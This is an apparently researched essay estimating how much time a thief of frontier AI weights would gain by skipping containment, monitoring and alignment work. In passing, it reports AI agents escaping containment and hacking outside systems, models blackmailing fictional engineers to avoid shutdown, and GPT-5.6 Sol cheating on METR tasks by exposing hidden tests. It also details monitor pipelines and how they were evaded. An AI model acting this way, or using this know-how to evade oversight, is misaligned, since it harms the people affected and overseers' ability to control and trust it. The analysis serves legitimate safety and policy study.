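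Even a genuine six-week delay may postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The median result was a delay of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic can keep improving its methods on smaller runs, and the large run should benefit from those improvements by January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei also says continuing research will make up for some of the delay, though by no means all of it.

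Anthropic's next large model could well come out six weeks late and still be better than the one the company would have trained in November. The six-week delay matters to someone racing to have the best model in February, but two or three days is a better estimate of the delay for someone racing towards AI that can do most research by itself.

Applying Lifland's ratio of about one day lost for every 14 to 21 days of delay to OpenAI's 25 to 49 days gives a loss of about one to four days. That is probably too low because OpenAI, unlike Anthropic during its delay, stopped reinforcement learning, which has recently produced much of the improvement in models. In September, OpenAI also stopped using its best research assistants, which Anthropic kept using during its delay.

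### Which of these days a thief would save

OpenAI spent most of the lost time on containment. It isolated code written by its models more strictly, cut research clusters off from the internet, and extended the monitoring that can stop a run. A thief could skip all of this and train through the summer without a break, but the thief's agents might then do what OpenAI's agents did.

Such incidents could make a theft harder to hide, because outsiders can detect them. Hugging Face noticed the July break-in itself, a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In September, the operator of the public chatbot could have kept a record of the questions it received. When AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, the research lab Transluce noted that their tactics resembled those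 of agents it had previously attributed to OpenAI, though it did not confidently attribute the attempts to the company.

A model built from stolen weights might retain such habits. If it broke into another company's systems, investigators could recognise the style and ask the original developer. The developer would find no matching activity in its own logs and would have good reason to suspect a theft. An agent that escaped the thief's control could also damage the thief's own systems. The models in the July incident compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure before they reached anyone else's.

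All this is inference, and some thieves might worry very little about exposure. A state might accept the risk and keep training if it expects the theft to become public anyway, or if it is already in open conflict with the victim's government.

A thief might also need less work than OpenAI to contain its models. OpenAI had to rebuild clusters that its researchers were already using, whereas a secret project could start with one closed off from the internet. But OpenAI also wanted its models to keep learning how to search and browse, so it built what it calls an "offline world" of stored web pages. It still keeps some outside connections to operate and monitor the experiments. A thief who wants equally capable agents would have to build a similar offline world or let them train on the live internet.

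The victim would again have done some of the thief's work. Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents attack copies of its infrastructure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and that Brotli's developers have since released repaired versions. A thief can download these too. Knowing the weaknesses in OpenAI's own configuration would help a thief less, because the thief's cluster will have different ones.

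A thief who wants to stay hidden would therefore save little of the 25 days of the two pauses. OpenAI also held its largest run for up to 24 days beyond the two-week pause, and used this time partly to secure the run's environment and partly to gather evidence that its models behaved as intended. A thief could skip gathering this evidence. That would save at most about 12 days, after allowing as before for the work that continued in the meantime, and close to zero if the run was not ready until mid-August. A thief who did not care about exposure could save the full 12 to 25 days, as long as its agents did no serious damage to the thief's own systems.

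Anthropic used its six weeks mainly to improve its alignment training and protect its weights against theft. It now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to prevent theft, and it has repaired more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. The threat of theft therefore slows developers down even if nothing is stolen. A thief has less reason to guard weights that cost it little, but a state that stole them would be unlikely to want a third country to take them or the original owner to find out where they were.

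### Repairs or a running cost

Some of the lost time clearly went to repairs that OpenAI will not have to repeat. Once it has moved a workload to an isolated cluster, later models can use the same cluster, and the offline web needs only updates. The second pause was also shorter than the first, even though it covered more of the company's work.

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August but had to stop it again 23 days later because of a gap that the summer's repairs had missed. According to Teknisk Ukeblad, OpenAI expects to need more pauses as the technology develops and new problems appear. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several more weaknesses from a pilot review of OpenAI's systems, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting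 its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

Each new generation of models will probably require another round of attacks on the containment and repairs to it. A cluster that held one generation may not hold the next, whose agents will be better at finding flaws. In October's published tests, OpenAI's own agents found flaws that its engineers had missed. These rounds need not stop training if OpenAI runs them early enough, so the pauses of 2026 may overstate how much containment delays a developer that has prepared for it.

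Both companies have made some of this delay mandatory. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and another before release. It also requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, as well as "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company acknowledges that these requirements slow releases but does not say by how many days.

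Anthropic has committed to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to make future models more capable, though alignment and security research are exempt. In February, it held Mythos Preview back from wider internal use for only 24 hours. If a new model would have doubled the pace of research, a 14-day wait loses seven days of progress per generation. A doubling is probably still an overestimate. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much, but not all, of that gain to AI assistance.

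Seven days is much shorter than six weeks, but the wait recurs with every model. Lifland calculates that if Anthropic kept the 14-day rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, several times the effect of the single six-week delay. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which would cause a proportionally longer delay. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

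A thief loses very little by ignoring a rule that makes companies wait two weeks before using a new model. Skipping the wait would lead to agents escaping only if the wait would have exposed a fault in the model. The rule also makes an early theft more valuable, because it increases the thief's head start in capability research from about a day to two weeks.

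## Measured costs of alignment training and monitoring

The stoppages of 2026 delayed OpenAI and Anthropic by whole days at a time. Monitoring and alignment training take up chips and researchers' time every working day, and may make a model worse at its tasks. To compare these effects with the delays above, one has to convert chips and test scores into days.

### What OpenAI's 20% covers

OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring adds an overhead of roughly 20% to the inference it monitors, which is still the best published figure. Inference is the computing that produces a model's output, as opposed to the computing that adjusts its weights. At that rate, every 100 chips running a monitored model require about 20 more for monitoring. OpenAI adds that the overhead varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads.

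Before the summer, OpenAI mainly monitored its internal deployments and its frontier reinforcement learning runs. It then extended monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use software tools. From 7 August it also monitored all other tool use by Astra. By November it was monitoring every internal deployment that uses tools and most other deployments of its frontier models. The total cost has therefore probably grown since the August estimate.

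NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the system as it stood in late October. The first checks are cheap and the later ones use more compute:

1. Small classifiers look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. A random 5% of the activity they pass goes on to the next stage anyway, in case they missed something.
2. A second AI model reads the agent's recent messages, reasoning and tool use.
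3. If that reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to check the evidence.
4. For sensitive work, a further stage compares the transcript with network logs and similar records before alerting a person.

Monitoring of frontier reinforcement learning and of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skips the lightweight first stage and starts with the AI reviewer. The monitoring overhead is therefore probably above average for the runs that matter most in a race.

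Training can continue during the investigations. OpenAI leaves flagged samples in the training data with their rewards unchanged, because a model that lost reward whenever a monitor caught it might learn to hide its misconduct. The monitoring directly delays work only when an alert is serious. Staff then have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

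A thief who skipped this safety work would also lose the warnings it provides. When OpenAI replayed the July break-in with its new monitors, they raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Diario TI notes in *OpenAI*, an article on the monitoring system, that nobody outside the company has published a validation of this test.

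### Converting the overhead into days

The 20% is a share of monitored inference, which is only part of what a developer uses its chips for. Pretraining involves no agent with tools to monitor, reinforcement learning also spends compute on updating the weights, and researchers run many small experiments on weaker models. Skipping monitoring would therefore free less than 20% of a thief's total compute, unless the thief used its chips almost entirely for the most heavily monitored kinds of work. OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

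Let *w* be the fraction of a developer's working compute (everything except the monitors) that goes into monitored inference. Switching off the monitors and using their chips for research multiplies the working compute by 1 + 0.2*w*. If research speed is proportional to working compute raised to the power *a*, it increases by a factor of (1 + 0.2*w*)ᵃ.

As an illustration, if all the compute were monitored inference (*w* = 1), the thief would work 1.2 times as fast if progress were proportional to compute (*a* = 1), and about 1.10 times as fast if progress grew with the square root of compute (*a* = ½).

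A job that takes T days at the old speed takes T divided by this factor at the new speed. The table shows the result for a 150-day model generation, as in the example near the start.

| Share of working compute that is monitored inference | Days saved if progress is proportional to compute | Days saved if progress grows with the square root of compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 25 | 13 |
| Half | 14 | 7 |
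| A quarter | 7 | 4 |
| A tenth | 3 | 1 |

The right exponent is unknown but probably below one, since extra chips do not help people think of better experiments, and many experiments repeat what others have already shown. The share of compute under monitoring is also a guess. If it is a quarter to a half, the thief would save about 4 to 14 days per generation. That is much more than skipping outside tests would save, and unlike the savings from avoiding stoppages, it recurs as long as the monitoring continues.

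The share should rise as AI agents do more of the research, because OpenAI monitors agents that work with tools. A developer whose agents did nearly all of the research would be close to the top row of the table.

Developers can spend less on monitoring by checking only a sample. In April 2026, Anthropic used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to check the work of Mythos Preview and other models inside the company. One monitor read all the replies with extended reasoning from the most common agent software. Among other replies with extended reasoning, it read only 5% of those that showed signs of tool use. A second monitor, which also read the prompts, checked a quarter of the exchanges in which common agents took actions. Since an agent's session usually has many actions, this sample covered most of the prompts.

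This system had gaps that a cautious developer might not accept. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get past it, and the monitors caught almost none of the attempts that used the best strategy. The system also did not cover reinforcement learning, which had separate checks. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier models as agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, so its costs have probably moved closer to OpenAI's.

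The 20% also excludes the extra inference compute a developer may use to run a model that is easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that models which reason for longer in writing tend to be easier to monitor. A developer can often choose between a large model that reasons briefly and a smaller one that reaches about the same ability by reasoning at length. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more inference compute. A developer that chose it for safety would use this extra compute even before running any monitors, while a thief could choose whichever model needed less.

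### What alignment training cost in 2022

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) gives the first careful figures for the compute used in alignment training. The figures are for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, and are in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ calculations per second for a day.

| Stage, for the largest model | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
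| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining of GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Training on example answers | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning from human preferences | 60 | 1.6% |

The two alignment stages together used 1.8% as much compute as pretraining. At that ratio, a developer today who pretrained a model for 90 days would need about a day and a half for alignment training on the same chips.

Most of InstructGPT's alignment training made the model useful, so a thief would not want to save time by skipping it. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. Without such training, the thief would have a worse product and a worse research assistant.

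The training lowered scores on some standard language tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these losses by mixing some pretraining data into the reinforcement learning. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that small models got substantially worse at many tasks after such training, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better.

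These results are a poor guide to the compute used in 2026. Reinforcement learning now uses far more compute than it did for InstructGPT, and alignment work happens during much of training, so no single item in the compute budget corresponds to InstructGPT's 60 petaflop/s-days.

### Whether safety training makes reasoning models worse

Since 2025, researchers have measured the effect on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a way to avoid the loss, gives an exact definition. Let J(θ₀) be a model's reasoning performance before safety training and J(θ) its performance afterwards. The safety tax is then

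max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ)).

The tax is the number of percentage points of accuracy a model loses, or zero if its accuracy stays the same or improves.

Safety training can greatly reduce a model's reasoning accuracy. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang and colleagues took models that reasoning training had made less safe, fine-tuned them on one of two safety datasets, and compared their reasoning accuracy on three benchmarks before and after. DirectRefusal, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests outright, lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-32B by 15.16 points and that of LIMO by 14.64. SafeChain, the other dataset, lowered accuracy less but left the models less safe than DirectRefusal did.

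On a benchmark where the best scores rise by 30 points a year, a loss of 15 points would correspond to six months of progress. If safety training lowered a frontier model's score by that much, skipping it could gain a thief more time than anything else discussed so far.

The training data may cause much of the damage, though. Safety datasets usually contain reasoning written by a different model or by people. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests whether this mismatch harms the model being trained. Its method, DGR, rewrites an existing safety dataset to resemble that model's own output. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, DGR raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% on the DirectRefusal dataset and by 21.2% on the R1-ACT dataset, while the models remained about as safe. Models also lost more reasoning ability the further the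 data were from their own style.

The correlation fits the mismatch explanation well, but it could have other causes. If that explanation is right, a developer could avoid much of the loss by having a model rewrite the training data, which would take some compute but far less than six months.

Other researchers are less optimistic. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning "inevitably" causes. Its evidence includes work by Lin and colleagues, who found that training on human preferences made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions. The best remedy they tested was model merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model. According to the survey, such remedies still leave a small loss. "Inevitably" seems too strong, since some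 of the larger models tested by Bai and colleagues improved.

The order of training is another reason to doubt that frontier developers lose 15 points. Huang and colleagues did the safety training last, so no later training could restore the reasoning ability it had damaged. Frontier developers can do some safety training earlier, then use reinforcement learning to repair any loss of ability. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained Claude models on alignment documents before reinforcement learning, and the improvement in behaviour persisted through it.

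Anthropic's results with Mythos Preview also suggest that the alignment tax is modest. The company called it the best-aligned model it had released by almost every measure, yet its gain in ability over Opus 4.6 was larger than the gains between earlier releases. Anthropic did not train a version without the alignment work for comparison, so that work may still have lowered the model's scores by a few points. A loss of one or two points on the benchmark above would amount to 12 to 24 days of progress and would be hard to notice among the other changes between models.

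If alignment training lowers a model's test scores by a few points, a thief who skips it would reach the next model sooner only to the extent that the lost points reflect skills used in AI research. A model that declines to help with weapons, for example, may score lower on some tests without being any worse at writing training code.

### The months spent on blackmail

Some alignment problems take a long time to solve even though the solution needs little compute. In 2025, Anthropic found that its models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers in tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's summary of the research, reports that Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of cases.

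Kutasov and colleagues trace the behaviour to a gap in the training data. Nearly all of the alignment data for Claude 4 was ordinary chats without tools. When the model acted as an agent in a dramatic story, it reverted to what it had learned in pretraining, which included a lot of science fiction about misbehaving AI.

Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in situations that closely resembled the test. This used 30 million tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) and reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its values reduced it far more.

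| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in situations like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of situation, with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

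Even the largest of these datasets would be less than a hundred-thousandth the size of a ten-trillion-token pretraining set, and the final training takes negligible compute. The time went into finding out which data worked. Kutasov and colleagues describe trying many variants of the datasets as one of the most important parts of the work.

Release dates give a rough limit on how long the repair took. Anthropic saw the problem while training Claude 4, which it released in May 2025. Sonnet 4.5, released that September, almost never blackmailed anyone, but Anthropic had trained it on situations like those in the test. In unfamiliar situations, it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, released in November. Counting from the release of Claude 4, Anthropic therefore took roughly four months at most to fix the behavior in situations like those in the test, and about six to fix it more broadly.

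Very little of this work can have delayed the next model, because Anthropic kept training and releasing models in the meantime and the researchers could run most of their experiments on existing models. The solution has also lasted, as every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) has a perfect score on the blackmail test. If the work took six months and benefited six later models, that would be one month of parallel work per model.

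Skipping alignment training would save a thief building a successor to a stolen Claude model only the work of preparing a small training set and running a few experiments, as long as the new model's faults resembled the old ones. The thief could otherwise follow the published method, including its most important step, in which Claude rewrites each answer to fit Anthropic's principles for it. Without that step, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. Fixing new kinds of faults would take new research, so skipping that work would save more time.

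### Staff and compute budgets

Developers disclose very little about their total spending on safety. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. In May 2024, Fortune reported that the team had never received that much, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. The 20% pledge is unrelated to the monitoring overhead of 2026.

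In August 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems, as quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog. He did not say what share of the company's compute this was. The share would matter for a thief because alignment research and monitoring both use chips.

Most of the published figures for hours of human work are small. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts to check that the automated graders and monitors had not missed anything important. In normal operation, they reviewed about 50 agent sessions by hand each week. If each review took half an hour, which is only a guess, the total would be 25 hours a week, less than one full-time job. This was possible because earlier automated stages filtered out 95% of the first-stage alerts from one of the monitors.

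These figures leave out the people who build the monitors and the training data. Those people are hard to count because much of their work also improves the model's abilities. For example, Anthropic checks its training environments (the simulated tasks used in reinforcement learning) for loopholes before using them, and has found many faults. A thief would want to find these loopholes too, because they let a model earn a high score without learning the task. Anthropic also set up a task force on reward hacking, whose work counts as both safety and quality control.

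As an illustration, suppose a thief has 100 researchers, and a careful developer of the same size would assign ten of them to safety work that does not make the model more capable. Moving those ten to other research would increase its staff from 90 to 100. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, the thief would save 15 days on a model generation that takes the careful developer 150 days. If progress were proportional to the square root of that number, the thief would save about eight. The actual share of staff doing safety work could be smaller or larger than a tenth, and alignment specialists would not all be equally good at other research.

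Labour delays the next model most clearly when training has to wait for a person. At the end of August, Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning, but some high-risk environments were still paused until someone could review them by hand. The length of that delay depends on how many qualified reviewers the company has and how many environments are waiting. A thief could start training in those environments at once, but would discover any problems the reviews were meant to catch only afterwards.

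## Developers that do less safety work, and whether they are faster

If safety work adds days or weeks to each model generation, a developer that does less of it should gain ground on the others. There is no public case of a thief stealing a frontier model and building successors from it, which would be the most direct evidence. The nearest substitute is a comparison between companies that publish very different amounts of safety work. In the cases below, the companies that publish little are Chinese.

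### Disclosure and release frequency

OpenAI and Anthropic usually publish a system card with a major model, covering dangerous abilities, misbehaviour and safeguards. When the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it gave no results for cyber abilities, safeguards or agent security (resistance to outsiders who try to hijack an AI agent), according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A month later Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3, none of which concerned safety (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026).

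The table lists disclosure alongside release dates and scores from Epoch AI, a research organisation. The scores are from its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. The intervals are averages calculated from Epoch's dates.

| Developer | Safety results published | Average interval between main versions | Best of these versions, ECI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
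| OpenAI | Extensive | 52 days (GPT-5 to GPT-5.5) | 158 |
| Anthropic | Extensive | 85 days (Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.7) | 156 |
| Moonshot AI | None among the benchmarks for Kimi K3 | 83 days (Kimi K2 Thinking to K2.6) | 152 |
| Z.ai | None on cyber, agent security or safeguards for GLM-5.2 | 63 days (GLM-4.6 to GLM-5.1) | 150 |

In this small group, the companies that publish less about safety do not release models more often. Release intervals are a poor measure of research speed, because a new version can be anything from an existing model with a few weeks of extra training to an entirely new model.

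What a developer discloses is also an imperfect guide to the safety work it does. Z.ai published nothing on agent security, yet CAISI could not hijack its GLM-5.2 model with publicly known attacks. Against attacks designed for each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), but not as long as the American closed models. Z.ai probably did some security work that it did not report. According to Fudan University, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much companies reveal about their models, fell from 58 to 40. But companies that reveal less about their training data have not necessarily tested less.

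### The size of the lead

Every model at the frontier since 2023, as measured by the ECI, came from the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models were seven months behind on average over that period, with a range of four to 14 months. More recent estimates are mostly between four and eight months, but they measure different things.

Epoch finds that open-weight models from any country have lagged by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that publishes on AI risk, reports that the best Chinese models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. In CAISI's own tests of cybersecurity, software, science and mathematics, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by about eight months.

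The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate, from October 2026, of six to seven months for cyber abilities.

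| Source | What it compares | Lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | General ability of open-weight and closed models | 4 months |
| 80,000 Hours | General ability of Chinese and American models | 6.5 months |
| CAISI | General ability of GLM-5.2 and American models | 6 months |
| AISI | Hacking ability of open-weight and closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking ability of open-weight and closed models | 6 to 7 months |

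The four-month figure may be too low. It corresponds to a gap of eight ECI points. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced by an average of 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace eight points take nearly seven months. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Developers' own claims make the gap look even smaller than public benchmarks do. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private CAISI software test.

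All of these estimates measure how long ago the leaders had the capabilities that the followers have now. The followers can take longer than that to reach today's frontier. For Kimi K3, scaling01 calculates a gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months by this measure, but expects Moonshot and Z.ai to match Claude Mythos Preview only about eight and a half to nine months after its release.

Skipping safety work might save one to four weeks per generation, based on the earlier sections' estimates for monitoring and Anthropic's 14-day wait, plus an allowance for stoppages. That is 6% to 23% of a four-month lead, or 4% to 14% of a lead of six and a half months. A follower that saved four weeks per generation and matched the leader in everything else would need more than four generations to close a four-month lead, or nearly two years at 150 days per generation. If it saved only one week per generation, it would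 need 17 generations.

A thief, by contrast, closes most of the gap in finished models at once by stealing the newest one. That saves months, while skipping safety work afterwards saves weeks. The thief would still need chips to build the next model, and the Chinese developers are weakest in chips.

### The gap in computing power

The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, which also cites an estimate that this difference alone should put China about 13 months behind. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the commission that advises the US Congress on China, also links the American lead to greater computing power.

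A sixteenfold increase in compute is four doublings. If every doubling is worth the same amount of time, each is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months, and a head start of *d* months is equivalent to multiplying compute by 2^(*d*/3.25). A one-week head start is then equivalent to 5% more compute, and a four-week head start to 22% more. A developer with a sixteenth of its rival's chips cannot make up the difference by cutting safety work, even if the cuts do make it faster.

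Individual models show the same pattern. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 on the ECI but came out almost six months later.

Chinese models are therefore closer to the frontier than one would expect from their developers' chips. 80,000 Hours attributes this largely to distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model millions of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that distillation closes about half the gap, the same effect as having four times as many chips. On the scale above, four times the chips are worth six and a half months, so the two estimates agree. But they may rest on the same assumptions, in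 which case their agreement is little evidence that either is right.

### Distillation as the closest thing to theft

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) names them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The companies allegedly extracted billions of tokens and spread their requests over many providers and platforms to avoid detection.

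The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, they alleged that Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5. If the allegation is right, and Moonshot had no access to Fable 5 before its release, it collected the model's answers and trained on them in about five weeks.

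The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state, which they said was "likely" aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) objects that threats of sanctions over stolen intellectual property underplay Chinese innovation. How much the copying helped is uncertain. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) argues for sanctions but concedes that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside.

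Distillation gives the copier much less than theft would. The copier sees only the answers that the victim's safeguards let through, and needs a capable model of its own to train on them. Those safeguards may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking than at other things. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. It gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot trained mostly on Claude's answers about other subjects, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests.

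Z.ai's GLM-5.2 doesn't fit this explanation well. The agencies accuse Z.ai of distillation too, but CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking, where it matched a model from February 2026, than in general ability, where it matched one from December 2025.

Whether the copies lost safety properties is only partly clear. Anthropic argues that models built by large-scale distillation are unlikely to keep the original's guardrails, as Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reports, but this is an argument and not a measurement. The government tests do show weaker safeguards than in American models:

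- GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used known jailbreaks. It never refused to develop exploits as an agent, and it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones.
- Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on the simulated network.
- DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

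Showing that distillation caused this would require a version of the same model trained without the copied answers. The institutes had no such version, and the Chinese developers may instead have put less effort into refusals. The American models also had external filters in CAISI's safeguard tests.

A thief would worry more about a model cheating on research tasks than about weak refusals, but the published tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 do not measure such cheating. Copies are not the only models that cheat. Chatham House mentions research that AISI published in July 2026, in which every model tested sometimes cheated to reach its objective.

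### Why a saving of weeks would not show

The published comparisons are too coarse to show whether Chinese developers save one to four weeks per generation. Even the size of the compute gap is disputed. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gives the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of about five instead of 16. At 3.25 months per doubling, a ratio of five would put China just under eight months behind, while a ratio of 16 would put it 13 months behind. The two estimates may count different chips, but the five-month difference between them is more than five times as long as a four-week saving. If the lower ratio is closer to the truth, the compute gap accounts for most of the observed lag, and distillation and lighter testing may not have helped much.

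Another problem is that researchers date models from release, so a company that tests for a month longer appears a month less far ahead, even if its research is no slower. By scaling01's guess, the more thorough testing by American developers could add another month to the real gap. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement, and dating the model from then would lengthen its lead by six weeks. Followers also have an easier task, because the leaders have already shown which directions work.

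Comparing developers with similar amounts of compute would be fairer, but the scores are not precise enough to rank them. In February 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released a model that scored between 155 and 157 on the ECI. Each score has a margin of error of at least two points, which is about seven weeks of progress at the frontier's average pace.

Since 2023, no Chinese developer has taken the lead from developers with several times as many chips, which is evidence that cutting safety work is not enough to do so. The cuts may still have made the Chinese developers faster. The comparison also leaves out the most worrying kind of thief, one with about as much compute as its victim, because none of the Chinese developers has that much.

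## Tests and incidents that show what skipping alignment work costs the user of a model

The estimates so far count skipped safety work as time gained. The main objection is that a thief who skipped alignment training might lose weeks to a model that cheats, invents results and wrecks experiments, and end up slower than the victim.

The earlier estimates put the thief's saving at one to four weeks per model generation. Unreliable models could cancel that saving by forcing the thief to repeat work. Suppose AI agents do half of the work in a 150-day generation, or 75 days' worth. Repeating 9% of that work, on top of what a careful developer has to repeat anyway, would cancel a saving of one week, and repeating an extra 37% would cancel a saving of four weeks.

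### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

METR measures models by their time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how many hours the task would take a skilled person. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its interim submissions that exposed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

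| How METR treats the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Excluding the cheating attempts, for example, left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR believed, based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, which is evidence against the highest figure. The lowest figure would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

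In working time, 11.3 hours is about a day and a half and 270 hours is nearly seven weeks. A user who accepted everything from Sol that passed its tests could believe that Sol handles tasks 24 times as long as those it can do without cheating. The user would then give Sol long projects and discover the problem only when something built on the results failed.

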